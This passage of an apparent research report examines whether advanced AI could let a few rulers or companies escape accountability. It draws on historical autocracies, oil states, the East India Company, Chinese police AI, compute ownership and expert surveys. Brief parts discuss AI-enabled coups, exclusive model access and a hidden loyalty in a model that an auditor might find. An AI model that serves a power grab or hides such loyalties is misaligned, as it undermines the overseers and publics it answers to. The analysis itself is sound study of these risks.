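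Mao's government could probably have prevented most of those deaths. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015) that more people died in regions that grew more grain per person. The state took a larger share from productive regions, based on the harvest it expected, and couldn't adjust when the harvest fell short. Local officials also had good reason to report the harvests their superiors wanted. A free press might have exposed the error, but so might an honest AI adviser, if the ruler wanted to hear it.

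Critics think Amartya Sen's rule that famines don't happen in functioning democracies is too simple. Olivier Rubin, in *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009), points to failures under elected governments in Bihar, India, in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. None came close to the death toll of China's 1959–61 famine. But the rule is hard to test, because defenders can always say that a democracy that let people starve wasn't functioning.

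Sen also saw that democracies could tolerate less visible disasters. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India in the 1980s had about 3.9 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's death rate at the time. About every eight years, democratic India lost as many extra people as China had lost in its famine. Newspapers pay less attention to children who die of diarrhoea every year than to a famine.

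The evidence against autocracy is clearer for mass killing. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, and he blamed authoritarian and totalitarian states for nearly all of these deaths. Many historians think his totals are too high. Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) partly avoids this problem by studying when mass killing begins. It compares 126 civil wars and regime collapses between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. Other things being equal, these crises were about three and a half times as likely to lead to such killing under autocracies as under democracies.

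All of Harff's cases began with an upheaval, which partly fits Seth Herd's view that frightened rulers are the dangerous ones. But Mao was firmly in control when he launched the policies that led to the famine. The Khmer Rouge did most of their killing after they had won their war, though they still feared Vietnam.

Democracies have also killed on a large scale, mostly people who had no vote. Michael Mann argued in *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005) that self-governing settlers, such as those in the United States and Australia, were often more murderous towards indigenous people than distant imperial officials were. Shared control of AI might have the same weakness if whole populations had no share in it. Voters in three or four countries could control their own governments and still use AI against everyone else.

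### Autocracies that did well

China also provides the best evidence that people can fare well under unaccountable rule. According to the World Bank, nearly 800 million people there escaped extreme poverty in the four decades after 1978, about three-quarters of the worldwide reduction. Even if the figures are considerably overstated, few governments of any kind have helped so many people so much. Singapore, which one party has governed since 1959, raised its GDP per head from about $500 in 1965 to more than $80,000 in 2023, not adjusted for inflation. Its infant death rate is now among the lowest in the world.

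Singapore under its ruling party and China after Mao are not very good models of rule by a few people whom nobody can restrain. Blattman and colleagues treat both as institutional autocracies. Chinese provincial officials competed for promotion by making their provinces grow, and senior party members could limit one another. Singapore holds elections that the ruling party could in principle lose. After a poor result in 2011, the government addressed two of the voters' main complaints by building more public housing and tightening immigration.

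China's success also began only after Mao died in 1976. Jones and Olken (2004), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used deaths like Mao's as a natural experiment. A leader's heart attack usually has nothing to do with the economy, so if growth changes afterwards, the leader probably mattered. They found that leaders mattered, especially in autocracies, and that growth tended to improve after an autocrat died.

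That finding helps explain why results vary so much between autocracies. When fewer people can block a decision, a leader can do more good or more harm. Blattman and colleagues found that growth rates varied much more among both kinds of autocracy than among democracies. Someone deciding whether to let an unknown person take power can't choose to get a leader like Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew rather than one like Zaire's Mobutu Sese Seko, so they have to accept the whole range of possible results, including the worst.

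### Governments that live on oil

A government that sells oil can pay its soldiers and officials without collecting much tax, and foreign engineers can do most of the skilled work. This is the closest historical parallel to the intelligence curse described earlier. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross found that, among 113 states between 1971 and 1997, those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending make people less inclined to demand a say in government, that oil money pays for stronger security forces, and that an oil economy doesn't create the educated urban workforce that often pushes for democracy.

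Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that oil states may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Many Gulf states, for example, had hereditary rulers long before anyone drilled there. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more autocratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Some of their results even suggested that resources helped democracy.

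Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect appeared only around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit, and rulers gained full control of the money only after they nationalized the wells. If Ross and Andersen are right, oil harms democracy mainly when the government itself receives the income. Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can even protect democracy in very unequal countries, because rich people have less reason to support a coup when the government can pay for schools without taxing them.

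Oil money's effect on ordinary people varied even more. Democratic Norway now has a state fund worth more than $250,000 for each inhabitant. Citizens of Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have far less political say, but they receive free health care, cheap housing and well-paid government jobs. Their grandparents lived mostly by fishing, herding and diving for pearls, and lost many children in infancy. By most material standards, these families are much better off with oil under an unaccountable ruler than they would have been without oil.

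In Qatar and the Emirates, the foreigners who do most of the work have fared worse than citizens, who make up only about a tenth of the population. Foreigners can work there for decades without gaining any claim on the state, and the government can deport those who complain. A ruler made rich by AI might likewise be generous to a few hundred thousand favoured people and treat everyone else as outsiders but, unlike the Gulf states, he wouldn't need the outsiders' work.

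Oman shows how much depends on the ruler. Two sultans from the same dynasty, neither of whom had to face an election, used the country's oil money very differently. Said bin Taimur, who ruled when Oman began exporting oil in 1967, distrusted modern education and kept most of the money. In 1970 the country had three schools and about ten kilometres of paved road. That year his son Qaboos overthrew him with British help, and then built schools and hospitals across the country. The United Nations Development Programme later ranked Oman first among 135 countries for progress in health, education and income since 1970.

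Qaboos may have been kinder, but he also had a rebellion to defeat in the south. Other oil rulers have also been generous when they feared revolt. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion in housing, jobs and benefits. So the generosity of Gulf rulers isn't good evidence of how rulers act when they don't fear revolt.

Equatorial Guinea was less fortunate under Teodoro Obiang, who took power in a coup in 1979. Companies found large oil fields in the 1990s, and for a time the country's GDP per head rivalled that of some members of the European Union. Yet a 2006 household survey found about three-quarters of its people in poverty. Human Rights Watch reported in *Manna From Heaven?* (2017) that, in the years with available figures, the government spent only 2% to 3% of its budget on health and education, while most of the money went into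 construction projects. Proper clinics for the country's million or so people would have cost a small fraction of the oil income.

Even so, life expectancy in Equatorial Guinea rose by roughly ten years between the mid-1990s and 2019, much as it did in African countries without oil. The country's rulers squandered a fortune, and its people would have done far better if they had shared control of it, but it's less clear that they would have been better off if nobody had found the oil. Oil has more clearly left people worse off in countries where it helped pay for a civil war. A ruler with no armed rivals would avoid civil war, though contenders might fight a war to become that ruler.

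### The company that ruled Bengal

Businesses have governed large populations before. In a Bloomberg column about the power of AI companies, Gautam Mukunda compares them to the East India Company, a British trading firm founded in 1600. It minted coins, ran courts, collected taxes and commanded an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. The soldiers swore loyalty to the company instead of the Crown.

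The East India Company won control of Bengal, in the east of India, by force, and in 1765 the weakened Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. The company had reason to take more money from the people of Bengal, because its shareholders wanted dividends and its employees wanted to go home rich. From 1767 the British government also took £400,000 a year from the company. The farmers whose taxes funded these payments could not vote for Parliament and owned no shares in the company.

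Rains failed in 1768 and 1769, and famine followed. Mukunda says the company raised taxes while people were starving. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, told the directors that the company had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, although he believed that at least a third of the population had died. That would mean about 10 million deaths. The historian Rajat Datta argues for a much lower figure, about 1.2 million. The drought would have killed some people under any government, and historians disagree about how many more died because of the company's policies. But collecting full taxes from a starving province must have made things worse.

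Parliament did not step in at once, partly because many of its members profited from the company. Mukunda writes that in the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held its shares or took payments from it. The company lost much of its independence only when it ran out of money. It asked for a loan in 1772, and in 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed a law regulating its government in India. Another law in 1784 put a government board in charge of its political decisions. The company's charter came up for renewal every twenty years, which allowed Parliament to intervene again, and it later took away the company's trading monopolies.

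The East India Company's rule ended after its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857. Britain crushed the rebellion, then took over the company's territory and army. The only restraints on the company had come from those it needed, namely lenders, a parliament that could refuse to renew its charter, and soldiers who could mutiny. An AI company with ample profits and automated security might need none of these. It would still have to deal with its own government, which could act faster than Parliament did if the company weren't paying the government's members.

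Putting the company under Parliament made it accountable to British voters but left Indians with almost no influence over it. In 1943, between two and three million people died in another Bengal famine, under officials who answered to London. India has had no famine on that scale since independence, which fits Sen's argument. American or Chinese control over the leading AI companies might protect people in other countries about as little as Parliament protected Bengal.

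### How long autocracies last

Company rule in Bengal lasted 93 years from the grant of tax rights. Most modern autocracies have ended much sooner. Geddes and colleagues report that autocrats last about seven years on average before someone ousts them, and that their regimes last about twice as long. A regime here means the group in power and its rules for choosing leaders, so one regime can outlive several rulers.

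How long a regime lasts depends heavily on its type. About 13% of military regimes end each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies. If those rates stayed constant, half of military regimes would end within five years, while half of monarchies would last 34 years and about 13% would last a century.

An autocrat's natural death rarely frees the people he ruled. *When Dictators Die*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, covers all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. Their summary for Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, compares these deaths with other ways of leaving office, such as coups, revolts and term limits.

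| What happened next | Ruler died in office | Ruler left in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup during the year of exit | 6% | 32% |

Coups and revolts happen because people already want change. When a ruler dies of natural causes, however, the supporters who had chosen to keep him usually agree on a successor to protect their own positions. Highly personal dictatorships are more fragile, but only 22% of them collapsed when the ruler died. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) says that death becomes the main way personalist rulers leave power once they have lasted twenty years, as Vladimir Putin had.

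When an autocratic regime fell, another autocracy replaced it more than half the time. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in autocracies led to democracy. Geddes and colleagues give the example of Iran, which has had two very different autocratic regimes since 1925 with no democratic period between them.

Rulers have strong reasons to hold on to power. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist dictators faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders in regimes dominated by a party. A personalist ruler has usually weakened the institutions that could have protected him in retirement. AI that removed the danger of a coup would make him safer in office but give him no new reason to leave.

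### Which lessons carry over to AI

Past rulers needed other people, which both protected their subjects and endangered them. An AI workforce would remove a selfish ruler's reason to keep people healthy and, judging by Equatorial Guinea, make neglect more likely. It would also remove the motive for slavery and other forced labour. The record of oil states suggests that a ruler who doesn't need his people may treat them very well or very badly, and that his character matters more than it would if he needed them.

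Foreign rivals have mostly restrained the worst governments. About three million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and Chinese reformers in the 1970s could see how much richer Japan and Hong Kong had become. Under a ruler without rivals, there would be no better-run neighbour for comparison and nowhere to flee. The ruler would also have no rivals to fight. This is the difference most likely to favour a single secure ruler, because so many mass killings have begun in wars and rebellions that lasting peace could save a great many lives.

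Mortality is a less obvious restraint, but a leader's death can change policy a great deal even when the regime survives, as it usually does. This happened in China after Mao, and the improvement in growth that Jones and Olken found suggests that many autocrats stay too long. If AI carried out a dead ruler's wishes indefinitely, or medicine kept him alive, his subjects would lose this chance of improvement. AI would then make bad rule worse without making good rule much better, since a good successor could already continue a good policy.

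AI-made abundance works in the opposite direction because, as Herd argues, it would make generosity cheap. A ruler who builds palaces instead of schools in a poor country might build both if output were a hundred times larger. But Equatorial Guinea's rulers could easily have afforded vaccines and clean water, so some rulers evidently won't spend even a little to help their people.

Most subjects of past autocracies also received antibiotics, vaccines and better seeds developed in freer countries. This is one reason child deaths fell almost everywhere, and autocracies look less harmful in the data than they might have been without this help. A ruler who controlled all advanced AI might still produce new medicines easily, but if he withheld them, nobody abroad could supply them.

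Finally, the historical record consists of many separate countries. Suppose one autocrat in ten is disastrous. In a world with a hundred autocracies, about ten countries suffer, and the others can trade with them, take in their refugees and learn from their mistakes. With one ruler for the whole world, there is a 10% chance that everyone suffers at once. The expected number of victims could be the same, but if that ruler were disastrous, no other country could help.

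## Observation: what deployed AI has done to power so far

The rulers in the historical record all needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and those who use AI today still need them. But AI already does some of the work that police officers used to do, and a few companies own most of the computers it runs on. These changes give some idea of whether power is shifting, in which direction and how fast.

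### Chinese police and facial recognition

The most careful evidence on AI and political control comes from China in the 2010s, when systems were much simpler than today's. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. In 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the province. The paper matched these contracts with news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020.

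They began by testing whether unrest makes police buy more. In simplified form, their equation is

AI(i, t+1) = β × Unrest(i, t) + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error

Here i is a prefecture, the level of government below a province, and t is a quarter of a year. The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between prefectures, and the quarter effect removes nationwide changes. Unrest and purchases are both measured in standard deviations, a unit of how widely figures vary. The estimate of β is about 0.20, so one standard deviation more unrest led to about 0.20 standard deviations more purchases in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

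Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A boom town, for example, might have more protests and more money for software. Beraja and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to pick, from 18 kinds of weather data, the conditions that best predicted local unrest on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Thunder was among the best predictors. A thunderstorm is not itself a reason for police to buy facial recognition months later, so if purchases rise after unrest that the weather helped to cause, the unrest is probably the reason. This method gave a higher estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38.

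Testing whether the purchases reduced unrest is harder, because police buy the most AI where people protest most. The researchers therefore measured how strongly unrest in each place responded to weather that tends to bring people out. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, one standard deviation more of this weather went with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. Where police had one standard deviation more AI, the figure was 0.69, a quarter less. The margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The reduction was larger where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

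AI purchases by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, which counts against the idea that modern, well-run cities simply have fewer protests. But police chose how much AI to buy, and the weather doesn't make that choice random. A prefecture that bought a lot might also have recruited more informers. The study also counts reported events, so it can't show whether people were afraid to protest or no longer wanted to. Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI provides part of the state's power to coerce, not that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

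A year after buying facial recognition, police forces were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small, real example of a ruler needing fewer people, and software, unlike an officer, can't refuse to identify a neighbour. But the officers at desks could still leak information or delay work, and someone still had to make the arrests.

The police also strengthened the industry that supplied them. Companies that won their first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest released about ten more software products within two years, an increase of nearly half. Some of the extra products were for ordinary businesses. These companies were also roughly three times as likely to start exporting as companies that won contracts from other public bodies in similarly restless places.

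Economists have often expected autocracies to innovate poorly, partly because inventors fear that the ruler will take what they earn. Bryan Caplan's hope that closed regimes would fall behind freer rivals depends on a similar expectation. In this case, repression helped pay for innovation, which then made repression easier. But Chinese companies in those years could sell to democracies and learn from them, so the finding doesn't show that an isolated regime would keep up.

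### Surveillance abroad and in democracies

Other governments have bought the same kind of technology. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 in which companies from 36 countries sold surveillance AI to buyers in 136. China was the largest exporter, but its 250 deals were only about 15% of the total, and the United States had 215.

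Mature democracies made about 18 purchase deals each on average, compared with eight or nine for autocracies and weak democracies. But autocracies and weak democracies bought a lot relative to their other advanced technology imports. They also favoured Chinese suppliers and bought more from them in years of unrest.

Those purchases coincided with a wider decline in political institutions. The software may not have caused the decline, since a government that is cracking down could buy cameras, jail editors and postpone an election in the same year. Beraja and colleagues found no damage to electoral institutions when mature democracies bought Chinese systems, which is some evidence that working elections and courts limit the harm. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so they show little about what today's AI could do to a democracy.

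A democracy can hold elections and still use AI against people with little power. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes how US immigration officers used facial recognition to search driver's licence databases for undocumented immigrants, using photographs people had supplied in order to drive. In another US case, police arrested a Black man because of a false match.

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, an Israeli system called Lavender, and police systems in China and Russia. They found that much the same features help authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected the features to differ greatly. These included officials reusing administrative data for policing, gaps in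 the law, and staff ignoring rules meant to keep a human in charge. Six systems can't show how common these problems are, especially since the researchers could only choose systems with enough public information in English.

Amsterdam built the sixth system, Slimme Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. Representatives of welfare recipients opposed it from the start. The city tested it in 2023, found that it was biased and dropped it. Officials in Xinjiang, where the Chinese system operates, do not have to answer in a comparable way to the people it flags.

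Sania and colleagues also found that dividing control doesn't always make a system accountable. If a company owns the cameras, a town pays for them and a police force in another state searches the records, each can blame the others when something goes wrong. For shared control of AI to be accountable, somebody would therefore have to be clearly responsible, and others would have to be able to remove or punish them.

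### What a few companies own

In November 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, complained that five companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. He said a few people governed the technology with "virtually no checks, no balances, no participation, and no accountability" (The Straits Times, *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*).

His figure matches an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The group calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It has also given slightly lower figures of about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Both pairs imply a rise of roughly one percentage point a quarter. The estimates compare chips by their maximum speed and leave out some owners, so small differences mean little.

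Power is divided among five rivals rather than held by a single ruler, and the companies that own the chips often don't build the leading models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) distinguishes who owns AI compute from who uses it, though its estimates of use are tentative.

| Company or group | Approximate share of world AI computing power, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
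| Five largest owners | 71% owned |
| Google | 25% owned |
| Meta | 10% owned |
| OpenAI | 10–15% used |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | 15–20% used |
| Five best-equipped developers of leading models | Under 50% used |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, which gives their suppliers some power over them. Some of these suppliers are also competitors. Anthropic rents chips from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent a whole data centre and part of another from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. A cloud company could raise its prices or decline to renew a contract, but it would also lose one of its biggest customers. This mutual dependence makes it harder for any one company to dominate, though it gives the public no say.

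The use of computing power may become more concentrated than its ownership has. Epoch AI gives a simple example, not a forecast, in which two developers start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple what they have every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the leaders had used up most of the existing supply, that spending would have to more than double every year for them to keep up their pace. Epoch thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated the whole economy.

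### Money, politics and restricted models

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. Reuters, citing one source, put it above $65 billion by the end of July. Few companies have ever grown so fast. Yet the US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so all of Anthropic's revenue would cover less than 1% of that. The United States is still very far from depending on AI income the way Kuwait depends on oil.

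Influencing politics costs much less than replacing taxes. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. That is about one day of Anthropic's revenue at its May 2026 rate. One of the fund's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports more regulation. The industry is therefore divided, but no donor of comparable size represents voters who want something that none of the companies want.

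Companies also decide who may use their most capable systems. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to a few dozen organisations, including large technology companies, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. This was probably safer than releasing the model to everyone, but a private company chose which banks and software firms got protection first, and people outside the company could not appeal its decision.

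This is a mild form of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues worry about in their work on coups. Anthropic announced the model and shared it with some of its competitors, which a company planning to take power would not do. Still, outsiders now have to rely on a developer's account of what its best system can do, at least until they can test it.

### How far ahead the leaders are

No developer has yet kept a large lead for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely considered the best model for about a year after its release in March 2023. Between March 2024 and March 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked first at some point on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' choices between anonymous answers. By May 2026, Epoch AI thought Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of Google in autonomous programming, but still considered Google a contender.

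Epoch estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Someone who doesn't want to depend on OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore download a model that would have been near the top about three months earlier. They still need chips to run it, and serving many users takes a lot of chips. Data centre owners therefore keep their control over who may use a model even after its developer gives up control by publishing the parameters.

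If AI speeds up research at the leading companies, though, the gap in ability could grow even while the lag stays at three months.

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it drops by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of these rates, a job that costs $900 today would cost $100 in a year and about $11 in two. Small firms, opposition parties and newspapers can now afford abilities that until recently only rich companies could buy.

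The newest models don't get cheaper in the same way, because the leading developers have something better by the time a given level of performance is cheap. Renting chips became about 30% more expensive in early 2026, which Epoch AI attributes to the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI. A small developer could pay less to run its old model while finding it harder to afford the hardware for a new one.

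Many people also use AI. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, or about a tenth of humanity. These users can check official claims, draft legal complaints and learn skills that once required an expert. They can also leave for a competitor, which constrains a company that needs their money. But they don't control what the company builds next, and they can't keep a model that it decides to withdraw. Wide use is therefore reassuring about concentration only while users remain important to the business.

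### Who could overrule whom in 2026

A dispute over military AI was the clearest test of whether AI companies and governments can restrain each other. Anthropic had supplied its models to the US Defense Department under terms that prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

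Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it had kept similar limits. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case.

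The government argued that voters elect the president but have no vote on Anthropic's terms of service, so letting any supplier decide which lawful operations the army may carry out would give an unelected company part of the government's power. Anthropic replied that surveillance law dates from before AI. The government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing, but it used to have too few analysts to make full use of them. With enough AI, "any lawful purpose" might include watching nearly everyone.

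The dispute shows that a company can refuse a government, but that refusing achieves little if the government can go to a competitor. A few companies that agreed on the same limits would have a stronger veto, but would also look more like the unaccountable group that people fear. Of those involved, only the court could order the government to stop, and it took about a month. That was quick for a court but would be too slow against a coup that succeeded in a day.

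In September the government and the companies were on better terms. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety.

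The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor who discovered a hidden loyalty or a reckless experiment might embarrass a company, but couldn't use the accord to fine it or stop a release. Embarrassment can influence a company while it depends on customers, staff and investors. The accord also does little to restrain the government, and a president who wanted AI for his own purposes probably couldn't be relied on to enforce it.

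Most users live outside the United States, but they have even less influence. According to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026), Türk told the UN Human Rights Council in September that delay benefits only the technology companies, their owners and their enablers. By November he had written to the leading developers asking for better safeguards, but he has no power to compel them. Key4biz's *ONU* (2026) reports that Trump, speaking from Shenzhen that month, rejected any global regulation of AI. China and the European Union can regulate what companies sell in their territory, but a small country that threatened to ban a leading model would mostly harm its own businesses.

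### What the companies admit

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making such decisions. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he said nobody had.

Amodei went further in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the risks of powerful AI. He listed AI companies among the actors that might seize power, although he worried more about governments, particularly China's. He pointed out that the companies control data centres, know how to build the most advanced models and can influence a huge number of users.

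The founders of OpenAI had the same fear about each other. In 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, emailed Elon Musk that the structure he proposed could give him absolute control over AGI. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that concentrate power too much.

Admissions like these deserve some weight, because a company gains little by telling people that it might be dangerous, though warning that a product could rule the world also advertises it, and rules written for that danger might burden smaller competitors. More importantly, a chief executive's discomfort doesn't let anyone else overrule him. Anthropic has given a trust whose members own no shares in the company the power to appoint most of its board. This does constrain Amodei, but the public doesn't choose the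 trustees.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within a week after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. People disagree about whether the board was right, but its formal power to remove him failed because the company couldn't function without its staff. If AI had been doing most of the research, the employees' threat would have been much weaker, and so would any future threat to leave over a chief executive's abuse of power.

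### Rulers who still need people

All the evidence so far comes from governments and companies that depend on others. Chinese police need officers to make arrests, Anthropic needs chips from its competitors, and the Pentagon needs suppliers. The evidence is therefore more useful for judging how likely concentration is than how bad it would be.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI is making rule by a few more likely. AI has probably helped an autocracy prevent protests with fewer police, and the five biggest owners of computing power are slowly increasing their share. If that share kept rising by a percentage point a quarter, it would pass 90% around the end of 2030. But competition among developers has remained strong, and older AI abilities have spread to hundreds of millions of people within months or a few years. These findings give more support to the prediction that existing governments,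 and a few companies that work with them, will gain power over everyone else than to the prediction that one company will rule.

Good behaviour today is weak evidence of how the same people would behave if nobody could restrain them. A company that offers fair terms while its users can leave might not keep offering them once they can't. Bad behaviour is only slightly more informative. Police in a Chinese prefecture buy facial recognition because they fear unrest, but the secure ruler Seth Herd describes would have no such fear.

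These cases also don't show how anyone's life compares with the no-AI baseline. Facial recognition already exists and would remain in that world, so its abuses are a fault of today's governments whether or not anyone builds more advanced AI. A closer test would be how a state that had automated most of its police and army responded to a large, peaceful protest, but no state has yet automated that much.

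## Surveys and choice experiments: what people say they would prefer

Nobody has yet lived under an automated police force and army, so pollsters and researchers have asked people what they fear, what they would ban and what they would give up to keep the right to vote.

### A monopoly or a ten-year wait

In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, polled his followers on three social media platforms. He asked whether, if a technology were too dangerous for everyone to have, they would rather let one group monopolise it or delay it by ten years. For AI, the choice was between giving one group a ten-year head start and making everyone wait ten years. The possible monopolists were a company, a government and a multinational body.

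Delay won all nine polls, and in seven of them it got at least twice as many votes as monopoly. The result surprised Buterin. He concluded that people don't trust any particular institution with so much power, and he wondered whether banning the most advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing it to a few developers.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the polls "extremely unscientific but probably high-signal" in his newsletter Import AI (2023). Each poll was small and included only Buterin's followers who chose to vote. Ethereum's appeal is that its users don't have to depend on a bank or a company, so his followers probably dislike monopolies more than most people do. If voters had no preference, delay would win all nine separate polls only about once in 512 tries. But all nine polls drew on Buterin's followers, so the same bias could have affected every result.

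In *AI 40 A Vision from Vitalik* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected instead that the same problem comes back when the ten years are over. Either nobody builds the technology, one group builds it first, or many groups build it at once. Someone who voted for delay might hope for better institutions by then, or might only want the problem to go away for a while.

The polls also provide little evidence about the no-AI baseline. In the invented scores near the start of this report, delayed AI was worth 70, mild rule by a few 60 and no AI 50. Someone with those preferences would vote for delay in all nine polls and still prefer the monopoly to never having advanced AI. Buterin didn't offer a permanent ban as an option, and his question didn't mention any benefits that people would have to wait for. He thinks the world would lose a great deal from a decade's delay, and he worried that the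 votes showed that people undervalue technology.

### What 272 experts feared

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a more careful method to find out what specialists worry about. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and read each other's anonymous reasons between rounds. This lets them correct misunderstandings without pressure to defer to the most famous participant. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and mostly worked at universities and other research organisations. They gave their first answers in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds.

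Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. Eighty claimed expertise in power centralisation, a broad category that also covers unfair sharing of AI's benefits. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). An expert who put 5% on negligible harm, 10% on minor, 35% on substantial, 32% on severe and 18% on catastrophic would give the risk an average severity of 3.48.

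Power centralisation scored 3.47 and came fourth out of 24 risks, though the top four were nearly tied.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

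Given the margin of error, the 18% could be anywhere from about 12% to 25%, so the order of the rows means little. In the last column, the experts thought sensible, affordable measures would more than halve the danger from competition but remove only about two-fifths of the danger from power centralisation. One expert explained that the organisations building AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes centralisation hard to reverse by technical means.

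All participants, whatever their expertise, could also choose up to three risks that worried them most. Power centralisation ranked second, chosen by 23.5%, behind cyberattacks and weapons at 26.8%. If everyone had chosen three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% of participants would have chosen each one.

The 18% chance of catastrophe covers more than permanent dictatorship. Financial losses above $100 billion, more than a million deaths, a worldwide collapse of democracy, or authoritarian lock-in each counted as catastrophic, while a single country's fall to an authoritarian takeover counted only as severe. An expert could have had any of the catastrophic outcomes in mind, and the study acknowledges that they may not be equally bad.

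The panel was probably more worried than other informed people. Specialists who volunteer for a survey about AI risks tend to take those risks seriously, and according to the study, experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Only nine participants worked at leading AI companies. Of those who gave a region, about 79% were in Europe or North America and two were in Africa.

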